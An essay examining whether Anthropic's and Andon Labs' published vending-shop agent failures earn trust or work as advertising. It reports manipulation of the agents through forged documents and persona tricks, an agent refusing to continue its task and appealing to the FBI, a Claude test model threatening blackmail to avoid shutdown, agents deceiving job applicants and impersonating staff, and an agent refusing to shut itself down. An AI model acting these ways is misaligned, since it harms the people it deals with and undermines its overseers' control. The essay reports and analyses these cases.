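# Funny AI agent failures as a reputation strategy for AI developers

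## The shop experiments and the failures they reported

Some AI developers publish accounts of their own systems failing in harmless and funny ways. The best-known come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, and on the morning of 1 April the model told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic described these events on its website that June, and one of its team leaders later recounted them on television.

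A comic failure story is a published account, told for amusement, of an AI agent's breakdown that did little harm. An agent is, roughly, a model that acts on its own. Such stories may help a developer's reputation, and people disagree about whether they should. A central question is whether the stories build earned trust or only make the developer more likeable. Earned trust rests on evidence of how a developer and its systems behave, and would fall if that evidence were bad. Another question is whether the stories give the public a fair picture of what can go wrong when an AI system acts on its own.

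The blazer episode began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the model running the shop referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, the firm that restocked the shop. No such person existed. Engineers call such an invention a hallucination. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed out the mistake, the model threatened to look for another restocking service. That night it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

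The next morning, the model promised to make deliveries in a blazer. When Anthropic employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a parcel, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then used April Fool's Day to explain its behavior. Its notes describe a meeting with security, which never took place, where someone told it that, as a joke, Anthropic had modified it to believe it was human. It gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to selling snacks.

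Nobody had planned a joke. Anthropic wrote that it did not know what had triggered the episode or how the model had recovered, but it conceded that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive. For example, the instructions had led the model to think it was using email when its messages were going through Slack, a workplace chat program.

### What an agent is, and how the shop worked

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a goal that takes many steps on its own, whereas a chatbot waits for a new message after each answer. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest design, in which a program calls the model repeatedly in a loop. On each pass, the model reads its task and the record of what has happened so far, chooses a tool, and gets back a result that goes into the record for the next pass.

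Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson run Andon Labs, which dates from 2023 and is Anthropic's partner in the shop. According to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, its main customers are AI labs that want to know how well their models carry out tasks on their own. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a page on the start-up investor's website, gives the company's aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Andon Labs therefore has an interest in both the failures and the successes in the stories that follow, because it sells tests that show how agents fail and hopes to build businesses that agents can run.

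Anthropic named the experiment Project Vend and nicknamed the shop agent Claudius. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was told that it owned a vending machine, that it should make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout, talk to customers on Slack and write emails. The emails stayed within the experiment. Andon Labs' staff played the wholesalers, without telling the agent, and also restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

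The notes were necessary because the shop's full history would have overflowed the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Such notes are part of a model's scaffolding, the instructions, tools and records that engineers build around it so that it can do a job. Anthropic blamed much of what went wrong on the scaffolding.

All the customers were Anthropic employees, who started trying to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Anthropic acknowledged that they were not typical shoppers.

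### Phase one: cubes, discounts and a refused $100

The first phase ran for about a month, and Anthropic published its account on 27 June 2025. The agent did some things well. When asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It also adopted an employee's suggestion to sell by pre-order, and refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances.

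The agent was much worse at handling money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online in the United States for $15, the agent said it would keep the request in mind when deciding what to stock. For a while it told customers to use the payment app Venmo to send money to an account it had made up. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, when a type of citrus fruit went from $2.50 to $2.95.

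Employees also found that they could talk the agent into discounts. It issued codes to people who pleaded for them on Slack, let others use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave some goods away. When an employee asked why it offered 25% off to Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of its customers, the agent praised the question. After more discussion it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

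As a joke, one employee asked the agent for a cube of tungsten, a metal about as dense as gold. Other employees wanted cubes too, and the agent began taking orders for what it called specialty metal items. It quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost and sold them at a loss.

Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net value and attributed the steepest fall to a large purchase of cubes. The AI news site The Decoder describes the chart as running from 13 March to 17 April 2025. Anthropic wrote that the shop failed to make money but did not say how much it lost. The only source for that figure is a weak one, Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*, which reads the line as starting at $1,000 and ending below $800. The loss of about $200 is therefore a journalist's reading of a graph, although nothing suggests that the true figure was large.

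Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius. It thought most of the mistakes came from missing scaffolding, and it suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant customers' requests. It believed better tools and models would fix many of these faults, and said AI middle managers were plausibly on the way. The post includes serious warnings about autonomous agents as well as jokes.

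### The email to the FBI

The most extravagant of the stories happened in a simulation, before the shop opened. Backlund and Petersson had built a test called Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It orders stock from wholesalers by email, and another AI model writes their replies. A formula calculates how much customers buy at the agent's prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

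Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong when the agent misjudged the timing of a delivery. Suppliers' emails gave an expected date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived, though the simulation could deliver them later in the day. It therefore got an error when it tried to stock the machine. Instead of checking again in the afternoon, as a person would have, it looked for a support team that did not exist and sent urgent appeals to an executive team. It had also misread the rules and believed that ten days without a sale would end the business, so it declared the business closed.

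The simulation kept charging the $2 fee. The agent treated the charge as theft and reported it in a message to the FBI's cybercrime division. When the program prompted it to continue its mission, it refused, saying the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement. After further prompts, it wrote a mock entry for a federal crime database, listing $24 in stolen funds, and then a notice that the business had become impossible under the laws of physics.

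Backlund and Petersson found breakdowns of this kind in every model they tested. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, checked its inventory once, too early, and concluded that a supplier had kept its money. It then sent him legal threats every day, shortening the deadline from thirty days to one second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote to the FBI, still had the best results in the test, with an average net worth of $2,218 across five runs, against $844 for the one human who tried the same task. The FBI email comes from an extreme run of a model that usually did much better. A business owner would care about such runs, but the anecdote alone doesn't show how often they happen.

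A far larger audience heard about it in November 2025, when the CBS programme *60 Minutes* visited Anthropic. Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, tells the story in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. Graham laughed as he told the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, that employees kept scamming the shop agent; one had got $200 out of it by claiming it had earlier promised a discount. He described the agent's appeal to the FBI as a sign of moral responsibility, and Cooper laughed too. The programme made clear that the email to the FBI never went out.

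A few details had changed by then. CBS News attributes the email to Claudius, although the run used an older model than the one that later managed the shop. In Graham's version of the blazer story, the agent invites an employee to come down to the eighth floor and look for its blazer and tie, whereas in Anthropic's post it promises to deliver the goods itself. These differences are small, but they suggest that anyone using the stories as evidence should check the written reports, which record which model did what and under which conditions.

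### Phase two: a chief executive and a profit

Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, published its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) between Anthropic's two posts. The report covers seven machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help. One agent held a "Happy Hour" during which it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. In the same promotion, it sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and ended up cancelling the orders. A human reviewer stopped another of its schemes, an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms.

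The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) came out on 18 December. Anthropic had moved the shop to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5, and had added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It had also given Claudius software for keeping track of customers, an inventory list that showed what each item had cost, a browser for comparing prices, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Claudius still could not pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check each purchase.

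Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a chief executive, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to go easy on customers. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. But Seymour Cash refused just over a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop all the revenue from a sale, while a discount would have cost only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the business may have made money despite Seymour Cash. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. On some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

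Employees kept testing the agents. A product engineer asked whether the shop would fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash accepted the idea and proposed terms of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price differed. Neither agent noticed that American law has banned such onion contracts since 1958. Another employee told them, and Seymour Cash apologized and dropped the plan.

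When someone else reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted and announced that a staff member named Mihir now ran the business. Anthropic had to take control back from him.

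Even so, the shop recovered. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reads Anthropic's weekly chart as showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. (The chart in the first post stopped at 17 April, so some of the heavy losses must have come later.) A third agent, which designed merchandise, helped with sales of T-shirts and stress balls. Some kinds of tungsten cube even became profitable, especially after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them. The shop lost about half the sale price on each hat with its own brand name.

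Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. Its prompts now made the agent look up costs and delivery times before quoting either, so prices rose and waits grew longer, but both became more realistic. This explanation is sensible, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of procedure because Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and range of goods over the same months, with no clean break between the phases. Anthropic also says that its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which may account for part of the improvement.

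### The Wall Street Journal trial

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic asked *The Wall Street Journal* whether its newsroom would like to be the first outsiders to try the newer shopkeeper. Joanna Stern, the journalist who agreed, wrote an article about the trial that the Greek newspaper To Vima also carries. The trial lasted three weeks. Andon Labs set up a cabinet with a large fridge and a touch screen but no locks or sensors, and Stern stocked it by hand. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the agent began with $1,000. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could place orders of up to $80 by itself.

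For the first week, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from phase one. It stuck to its rules while only a few colleagues were in the Slack channel, and told one of them that it would not order a PlayStation under any conditions. Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it responded by announcing a temporary giveaway. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, demanded that it stop charging altogether to comply with a fake company rule, and it cut every price to zero.

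Around the same time, the agent approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, which someone had presented as a marketing expense, along with bottles of wine and a live fish. It gave all of them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, according to To Vima's copy of the article. The paper later returned the console, which may be why the loss in the article's headline is only hundreds of dollars.

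A PlayStation 5 costs several times $80, so if Wilkins has the spending limit right, a person presumably approved the purchase that made the trial famous. The agent's judgement was still poor, but the people overseeing it could have stopped the order and seem to have let it through, perhaps because the purpose of the experiment was to see what would happen.

After a week Anthropic brought in the improved version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash in charge. For a while it rejected price cuts and special requests. Then Long came back with two forgeries. One was a document that described the shop as a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included fun for the *Journal*'s staff. The other was a set of notes from a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour Cash's approval authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, who accepted it after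 the two agents talked it over, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context window had filled up, so it lost track of its original goals among the many later messages. Graham was pleased with the outcome and called the journalists the most eloquent red teamers he had ever seen. He also said that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. That difference limits the trial's value as evidence for or against Claude as a product. The shopkeeper also faced dozens of clever people who were trying to break it.

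Andon Labs tried the same thing with another group of journalists in 2026, by which time it was running whole shops and cafés. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 of *Fortune*'s editors and reporters set out to break an agent called Vendo, whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to get them firearms or marijuana, or to act on a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff. But under dozens of requests at once, it lost track of orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then bought everything the night before the event, and the supplies arrived just in time.

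### Who tells the story

Who publishes a failure matters. Anthropic's two posts are the developer's own account, and Anthropic chose the experiment, the episodes and the tone. Andon Labs' safety report belongs in the same category because Andon Labs is a partner whose main customers are AI labs.

Anthropic invited a journalist in both the *Journal* and CBS cases. Stern could write what she liked, and she called the experiment a complete disaster. But Anthropic had picked the occasion and supplied the agent, and the worst that could happen was an empty fridge. It probably also had some idea of when the story would run, since its second post pointed readers to the *Journal*'s story, which was already circulating. *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) summarised the story for the website Boing Boing on the day the post appeared.

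Customers, victims, researchers and reporters also expose failures that the developer did not choose to show. A developer can respond to such an exposure well or badly, but it cannot have planned it, so only its own accounts and those of journalists it has invited can be part of a reputation strategy. That these accounts could serve such a strategy does not show whether Anthropic intended them to.

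Other developers have published similar material, though with less showmanship. An appendix to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the models of that name, describes an agent that played the video game *Pokémon Blue*. When the creatures in its team were low on health, the model's reasoning kept repeating that it had to heal them or escape at once. Google called this "Agent Panic", though it cautioned that the model was simulating panic, and observed that the model's reasoning seemed to get worse during these episodes. The agent also stopped using its route-finding tool for whole stretches. At another point it spent many hours looking for a packet of tea to give to a thirsty guard, although the tea exists only in later remakes of the game.

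The Pokémon case does not fully fit with either the developer's own stories or the exposures. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built the agent, and it played in public on the streaming site Twitch, where viewers had learned to spot the panics. Google described, rather drily, something an audience could already see. By contrast, almost everything known about the shop stories comes from Anthropic, its partner, or people whom either had invited in.

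## The case that publishing funny failures earns trust

Anthropic could have kept quiet about the cubes and the blazer, because the shop was in its own office and the customers were its own staff. Some people count the decision to publish in the company's favour. They think readers have better reason to trust a developer that explains how its product failed, in enough detail to check the story, than one that reports only successes.

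The clearest advocates of the view that publishing funny failures earns trust are the people at Anthropic and Andon Labs who publish the stories. They have an obvious interest in promoting it, though that doesn't make their reasons wrong.

### The developers' reasons

Anthropic argued in its first post that models will have limited economic value until they can work for days or weeks without help, and it called for more data on how close they are. Andon Labs had already simulated a vending business, so a real one was the next step. A small shop was a useful test because the work is simple. If a model couldn't run one, it was unlikely to manage a company soon, and if it could, people would need to think about the effect on jobs.

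Logan Graham, whose team at Anthropic looks for dangerous behavior in new models, gave CBS News a similar reason. His approach is to measure what models can do on their own and "run as many weird experiments as possible and see what happens". He said an owner might want a model to build a billion-dollar business, but would not want to wake up and find it had locked them out. He thought the shop had taught his team how to get an agent to plan for the long term and why models break down in the real world. When Anderson Cooper asked where the blazer had come from, Graham said his team didn't know.

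Graham told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic chose a vending machine because it is the simplest real-world version of a business. He treated everything that broke in the newsroom as something to fix, and said a model like Claudius would probably make its owners a lot of money one day. His interest in the failures is therefore partly an engineer's interest in a future product.

Before the shop opened, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a conference that "People laugh today when chatbots say something a little unpredictable", but that companies would have to control agents better than chatbots (Hays, 2024). A funny failure story could help by showing people the problem while it still does little harm.

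Critics have called Anthropic's frankness "safety theater", meaning that the company gets good branding from its warnings without promising any actual safeguards (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Amodei denied this when Cooper put it to him. He replied that people can already verify some of what Anthropic says, while the rest depends on the future and the company will sometimes be wrong (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). The shop stories are mostly verifiable because they describe events that have already happened, unlike Amodei's forecast that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

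Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, believe AI-run businesses are inevitable. In a blog post that Observer quotes, they say they would rather be "the ones running it first while monitoring every interaction". In April 2026 they opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card to run it. Luna hired two people, but Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay, so they should not lose their livelihood if the agent makes a bad decision.

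The founders do not expect this arrangement to last. blooloop, a trade site for visitor attractions, quotes their statement that humans will not be able to stay in the loop and that such guarantees will become "intractable". Their company profile at Y Combinator goes further: "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." Instead, they offer research on controlling agents, which they test in their own businesses. The founders' view matters to anyone who trusts Andon Labs because people are watching its agents.

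Backlund also worries about people focusing only on the failures, because then, he told Observer, "the message that these are actually quite capable doesn't come across". That message also suits Andon Labs' business.

### How a failure story could earn trust

The argument starts with a developer publishing an unflattering report about a product it sells. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers, who number around 300,000 according to CBS News. A post in which Claude can't price a metal cube could put some of them off. But this post did Anthropic little harm, so it's unclear how much such an admission proves about a company's honesty.

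An admission is more useful when it comes with details. Anthropic published an excerpt from the agent's instructions, a list of its tools, a diagram of the system and a chart of the shop's value, but not the full instructions or the total loss. Backlund and Petersson described their simulation in a research paper, so readers can check which model wrote to the FBI.

After months of testing, Anthropic's own employees had started to lose interest in Claudius, partly because an AI-run shop in the office had come to seem normal. Anthropic therefore let outsiders attack the agent by handing it to the *Journal*'s newsroom, which it called "an adversarial environment we didn't control". It added no sophisticated filters against manipulation in either phase. Joanna Stern, who ran the trial for the paper, wrote that the agent had offered to buy stun guns and pepper spray, and that she once found a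 colleague searching the side of the machine for cash that Claudius claimed to have left there. Anthropic's post includes neither detail and refers readers to the *Journal* for the full story.

The trial Stern described is now in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The database lists it under system safety, failures and limitations, and classifies the AI as the main cause and the outcome as unintentional. Researchers can use entries like this to compare funny failures with ones that were not funny. Because the entry is based on a journalist's account, there is also some protection against the developer leaving things out.

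The follow-up report is probably the strongest part of the case. In June 2025 Anthropic described what had gone wrong, guessed at the causes and suggested remedies: firmer instructions, better search tools and software for keeping track of customers. It also promised updates, so anyone following the project would have noticed if none had come. In December it reported that it had tried all of these remedies, without training a special shopkeeping model, and that loss-making weeks had become rare. Readers could compare the forecast with the result, and a bad result would have counted against Anthropic's explanation of the first failure.

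The comparison is imperfect because the first post charts the value of one shop, while the second charts the combined profit of all locations. Anthropic also chose what to measure. But it reported faults that remained after the improvements, above all the eagerness to please, which still made Claudius an easy target for staff. Some tried to buy gold bars from it below the market price.

Finally, the stories reach people who would never read a technical report on AI safety. Andon Labs says in its Y Combinator profile that its paper on the simulated vending machine got almost a million views and that the shop at Anthropic was "a huge hit". These are the company's own claims, and a view may be only a glance at a post. Still, funny stories can lead people to more serious material. Latent Space's introduction to its podcast interview with the founders mentions the call to the FBI over a $2 charge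 and, in the same sentence, agents that formed price cartels.

CBS News also paired the comic material with a darker Anthropic test, in which Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company. Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Anthropic says it has made changes and that Claude did not attempt blackmail when retested. An audience that hears both stories gets a fairer idea of what agents might do than one that hears only about the blazer.

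### The warnings in the Project Vend posts

Both posts contain serious warnings. In the first, most of them come straight after the blazer episode. Anthropic said the episode showed how unpredictable models can be when they work for a long time, though it did not claim that the future economy would be full of agents with identity crises. It also warned that if many businesses ran on AI, similar mishaps would have higher stakes and could distress an agent's coworkers and customers.

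Anthropic was also concerned about how quickly Claudius had turned on Andon Labs over the imaginary Sarah. Its alignment researchers, who study whether models do what people intend, had recently found that models could be so righteous and over-eager that they put legitimate businesses at risk. The report to the FBI about a $2 fee looks like a harmless case of the same tendency. If the email account had worked and the supplier had been real, the report would have accused an innocent firm of a crime.

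Another warning is that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. A confused human shopkeeper usually harms one shop, but if such agents manage a large part of the economy, their errors could set off further errors elsewhere. Sharing a model also makes one agent less useful as a supervisor of another. In the second phase, Claudius and Seymour Cash ran on the same model, and neither noticed that the onion contract was illegal.

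The most serious warning is about the shop succeeding. Criminals could use an agent that reliably makes money to finance their activities. Anthropic added that more intelligent and autonomous systems might in time have their own reasons to acquire resources without human oversight. It connected this to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, under which it checks whether its models can carry out AI research. An AI that could improve itself and earn its own money would be a new kind of political and economic actor.

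The comedy works against this warning, because a shop that loses money on metal cubes reassures readers on exactly this point. By December the shop had begun to make money, but Anthropic did not return to the subject in its second post. There it mainly warned that "the gap between 'capable' and 'completely robust' remains wide." Claudius had become capable of finding goods, setting sensible prices and completing sales with honest customers, but it was not robust, because people who set out to fool it often could. Anthropic expects the industry to struggle to design safeguards that cover such unexpected behavior without making agents useless.

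### What the press passed on

Anyone who read the full posts would have seen all of these warnings. Many more people presumably heard the stories through the press, and five pieces of coverage give some idea of what they were told.

The CBS News piece on the FBI email keeps the general worry about autonomy. It quotes Amodei near the top as saying that the more autonomy people give these systems, the more there is to worry about. Graham's remark about an owner locked out of the company follows soon after. The rest of the piece is mostly laughter about scams and blazers.

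Stern's article for the *Journal* is almost entirely comic. Near the end, she asks readers to imagine that the goal had been something important instead of the fresh emu eggs her colleagues nearly obtained. She also noticed how readily the newsroom had accepted Claudius as a co-worker. When the newsletter NextDraft passed her story on in its *Bottom of the News* item, it quoted only the passage about the chaos, with the free PlayStation and the live fish, and left out her sentence about the stakes.

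Observer came closest to distinguishing capable from robust. It noted that the vending business had become profitable, but that automating even a small business was not simple. It also described two incidents at Andon Labs' later businesses that are less funny than the blazer. Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI, on the grounds that this would put good candidates off. Mona, an agent running a café in Stockholm, impersonated an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence. These deceptions involved people outside the company, and they appear near a story about Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

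Lichtenberg's article in *Fortune* focused mostly on jobs. He reports Petersson's estimate that AI could already run a vending business, and might run something like Walmart in two years and health care in five. He also describes how the agent Vendo made Petersson pause by refusing a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control back to a human.

The five pieces convey the general unease about autonomy in places, but none mentions Anthropic's more specific warnings that agents on similar models might fail together, or that agents might gather resources for themselves. Five pieces are too few to represent all the coverage, and most of them were about interviews or later experiments, so their writers didn't have to summarise Anthropic's posts. Other writers drew nearly the opposite lesson. Wilkins opened his account of the *Journal* trial by suggesting that it might change the minds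 of people who still thought AI was ready to revolutionise the economy.

This weakens the argument from reach, because more people heard the jokes than the details, and those who heard only the jokes had little evidence to base their trust on. They could still reason that journalists and specialists were able to check the details and would have complained if the account were false. That is a reasonable basis for trust, but it depends on someone checking.

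### Public trust in AI developers

Amodei thinks the public distrusts companies like his. In a long post on X in August 2026, he wrote that ordinary people always suspect that companies, governments and the tech industry are "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He said this distrust was decades old and that no marketing campaign would undo it. He thought people would probably dismiss an advertisement saying that AI will cure cancer, but that "actually curing cancer" would work. He accepted the criticism that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises.

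Amodei expected results to do the most to restore trust. In the meantime, he proposed being honest about the risks. He called this right in itself and said it was no worse for public credibility than ignoring the risks, and possibly better. He was writing about risks in general, so his argument does not show that an amusing account of a failure works as well as a sober one. Ma reports no survey figures to support Amodei's argument.

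Anthropic's commercial success doesn't settle whether publishing funny failures earns trust either. Amodei has said that businesses value trust and reliability, and CBS News observes that the company's warnings haven't stopped it from gaining customers. But firms may buy Claude because it writes good code, regardless of what they think of the shop.

A survey that ranked AI companies by public trust would help only if it separated people who had seen these stories from people who had not, because trust also depends on a company's products, its politics and other news about it. To test whether the trust was earned, researchers could give some readers a follow-up report that the faults had been fixed and others a report that they had worsened. If both groups liked the company equally, they would be responding to the humor rather than the evidence.

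## The case that the stories are advertising

Other people see the same stories as advertising. Lionel Dricot is an engineer and science-fiction writer who blogs as Ploum. His post *Prepare for That Stupid World* (Ploum, 2025) called The Wall Street Journal's vending machine story "pure advertising" for both the newspaper and Anthropic. He published it on 19 December 2025, the day after Anthropic published its second account of the shop, and was responding mainly to the newspaper's video.

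Ploum wrote that the journalists seem to be doing their job by criticising the AI industry, but that viewers who laugh at the machine come away with a lesson that suits the company: "AI is not really good but funny, we must improve it." They do not ask whether anyone needs the product. Ploum thought nobody did, because vending machines have worked without AI for nearly a century, people still had to stock this one, and the chatbot made it more expensive and more likely to go wrong. He took the real message to be that AI will be everywhere, even where it is useless, and that people should get used to it.

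Ploum's best evidence comes near the end of the video. Logan Graham warns about an owner being locked out of the business, the journalist adds that Claude might have ordered 100 PlayStations, and Graham says the best people can do is probably to prepare for that world. The warning becomes a joke and then advice to accept what is coming, and Ploum complained that none of the journalists seemed to care. He also disliked Graham's flattery of the reporters, who spend hours chatting with a bot to get a free Coke and hear from Graham that they are the best.

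Ploum does not claim that Anthropic paid for the story. By "advertising" he means coverage that promotes the company as an advertisement would. Part of his argument misses the point of the experiment, because the agent replaced the manager of the vending business, who chooses the stock, finds suppliers and sets prices. An ordinary vending machine does none of that. But he is right about the human labour. Even in December, Anthropic said the agents needed a great deal of human support, both to stack the shelves and to get them out of trouble with customers. An AI-run shop had also come to seem normal to Anthropic's staff. The company thought this deserved further research, and it is the effect Ploum was worried about.

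FlowingData, a site about charts and statistics, repeated the part of the story where every price fell to zero and commented, "I assume Anthropic knew this would happen, which makes it a little less amusing". This is a reasonable assumption for the first week of the trial, because Anthropic gave the newsroom the same set-up that its own staff had talked into giveaways months earlier. But people who test a system by attacking it usually expect to break it and want to find out how, and Anthropic is unlikely to have foreseen the Soviet vending machine or the forged board minutes. The outcome of the second week was harder to predict, because the improved shopkeeper might have held out.

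*Anthropic’s Vending Machine Goes Rogue; OpenAI Won’t Take Its Medicine*, an article in the advertising trade publication AdExchanger, notes that Anthropic considered the trial a success because it showed what needed fixing, and asks why the company tested the machine on journalists "of all people". Anthropic wanted outsiders to attack the agent. Security researchers or paying customers could have done that too, but journalists also have readers. The claim of success is also rather convenient, since Anthropic could have welcomed either result. Claude would have looked good if the agent had resisted the newsroom, and its collapse gave the testers problems to fix.

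AdExchanger nevertheless doubted that the publicity had helped. Many companies were already trying to make money from AI and running into similar, less absurd problems. If the trial was an advertisement, it may have been a bad one, because marketers might wonder what an agent that can't reliably buy snacks could do for them.

### Failures and their remedies

Ploum was writing about a video, but the lesson he described also fits Anthropic's own posts. In the first, Anthropic promised "clear paths to improvement" for most of the failures before it had described any of them. The list of failures follows, and then come the explanations and remedies:

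| What went wrong | What Anthropic proposed |
|---|---|
| The agent gave in to requests for discounts | Firmer prompts and structured reflection on how the business was doing |
| It quoted prices without research | Better search tools |
| It struggled to learn and remember | Software for tracking dealings with customers |
| It made poor business decisions in general | In the longer term, training that rewards sound decisions and discourages "selling heavy metals at a loss" |

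Anthropic's AI agent ran a shop at a loss, yet Anthropic concluded from the experiment that AI middle managers are "plausibly on the horizon". It admitted that this might seem counterintuitive, but it expected tools and models to improve. It also reasoned that an AI manager would not have to be perfect, and in some cases would only have to match human performance at a lower cost. Each step is defensible, but a reader who came for the story of a failed shop leaves with a forecast that favours the company selling the model.

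Anthropic's diagnosis also protects its product. If missing scaffolding caused most of the mistakes, the fault lies mainly in what surrounds Claude. In the second post, Anthropic called the model "very intelligent" and mentioned its Engineering Blog, which explains how to set up agents well, advice obviously suited to businesses that build agents with Claude. Even the main fault that Anthropic traced to the model's training is endearing and sounds almost like a virtue. Anthropic thought the agents had made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

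The blazer episode does not fit this pattern. Anthropic offered no remedy for it, and in December mentioned it only in passing, still without an explanation. Seymour Cash's record as chief executive in the second phase also did little to support the forecast about managers, although the first post had imagined an AI telling people what to order and stock, which is not quite the same as managing another agent. A company writing only to sell AI managers would probably have left Seymour Cash out.

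The second phase did improve on the first, which is fair evidence that the promised remedies were not empty. The Decoder accepted that the business had stabilised but thought the path to profit had exposed deep flaws in the agents' autonomy. Anthropic made one of its frankest admissions in a joke about opening in New York and London, when it wrote that a cynic might object that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. Readers could easily laugh at the joke and overlook the admission.

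Anthropic's blackmail test, in which Claude threatened to expose an employee's affair, seems to have been both publicity and useful research. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Wanting to affect an audience doesn't make the finding false, since Claude did make the threat, but it can influence which findings a company publishes and how it presents them. In Project Vend, for example, Anthropic usually presented a failure together with a remedy.

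### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a science, technology and society scholar at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that inflates the technology it criticises. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about a "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps trying to sell to investors. The ray stands for the overblown claim that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds repeats that claim, and may make Meta more attractive to investors. Vice applied the term to predictions that AI will ruin us all, and said people make such predictions when they are selling something.

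The term "criti-hype" fits the shop stories badly, because criti-hype exaggerates what a technology can do and Claudius made Claude look weaker than many buyers might have supposed. Some of the serious warnings in the same posts come closer to criti-hype. For example, the warning about a self-improving AI that earns its own money also suggests how powerful Anthropic's products might become.

Vinsel made another complaint in 2024 that fits the press coverage better. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he objected that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study heavily hyped inventions that few people use yet, and that therefore cause little of today's harm. Journalists gave a lot of attention to one such invention, a newsroom fridge run by AI.

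The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts that fear is a good way to sell anything. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) compares the big AI companies to a salesman whose microwave cooks food perfectly but paralyses the family and might destroy the human race. Smith would send the salesman away and call the FBI. If Smith is right, marketing is a poor explanation for the companies' warnings.

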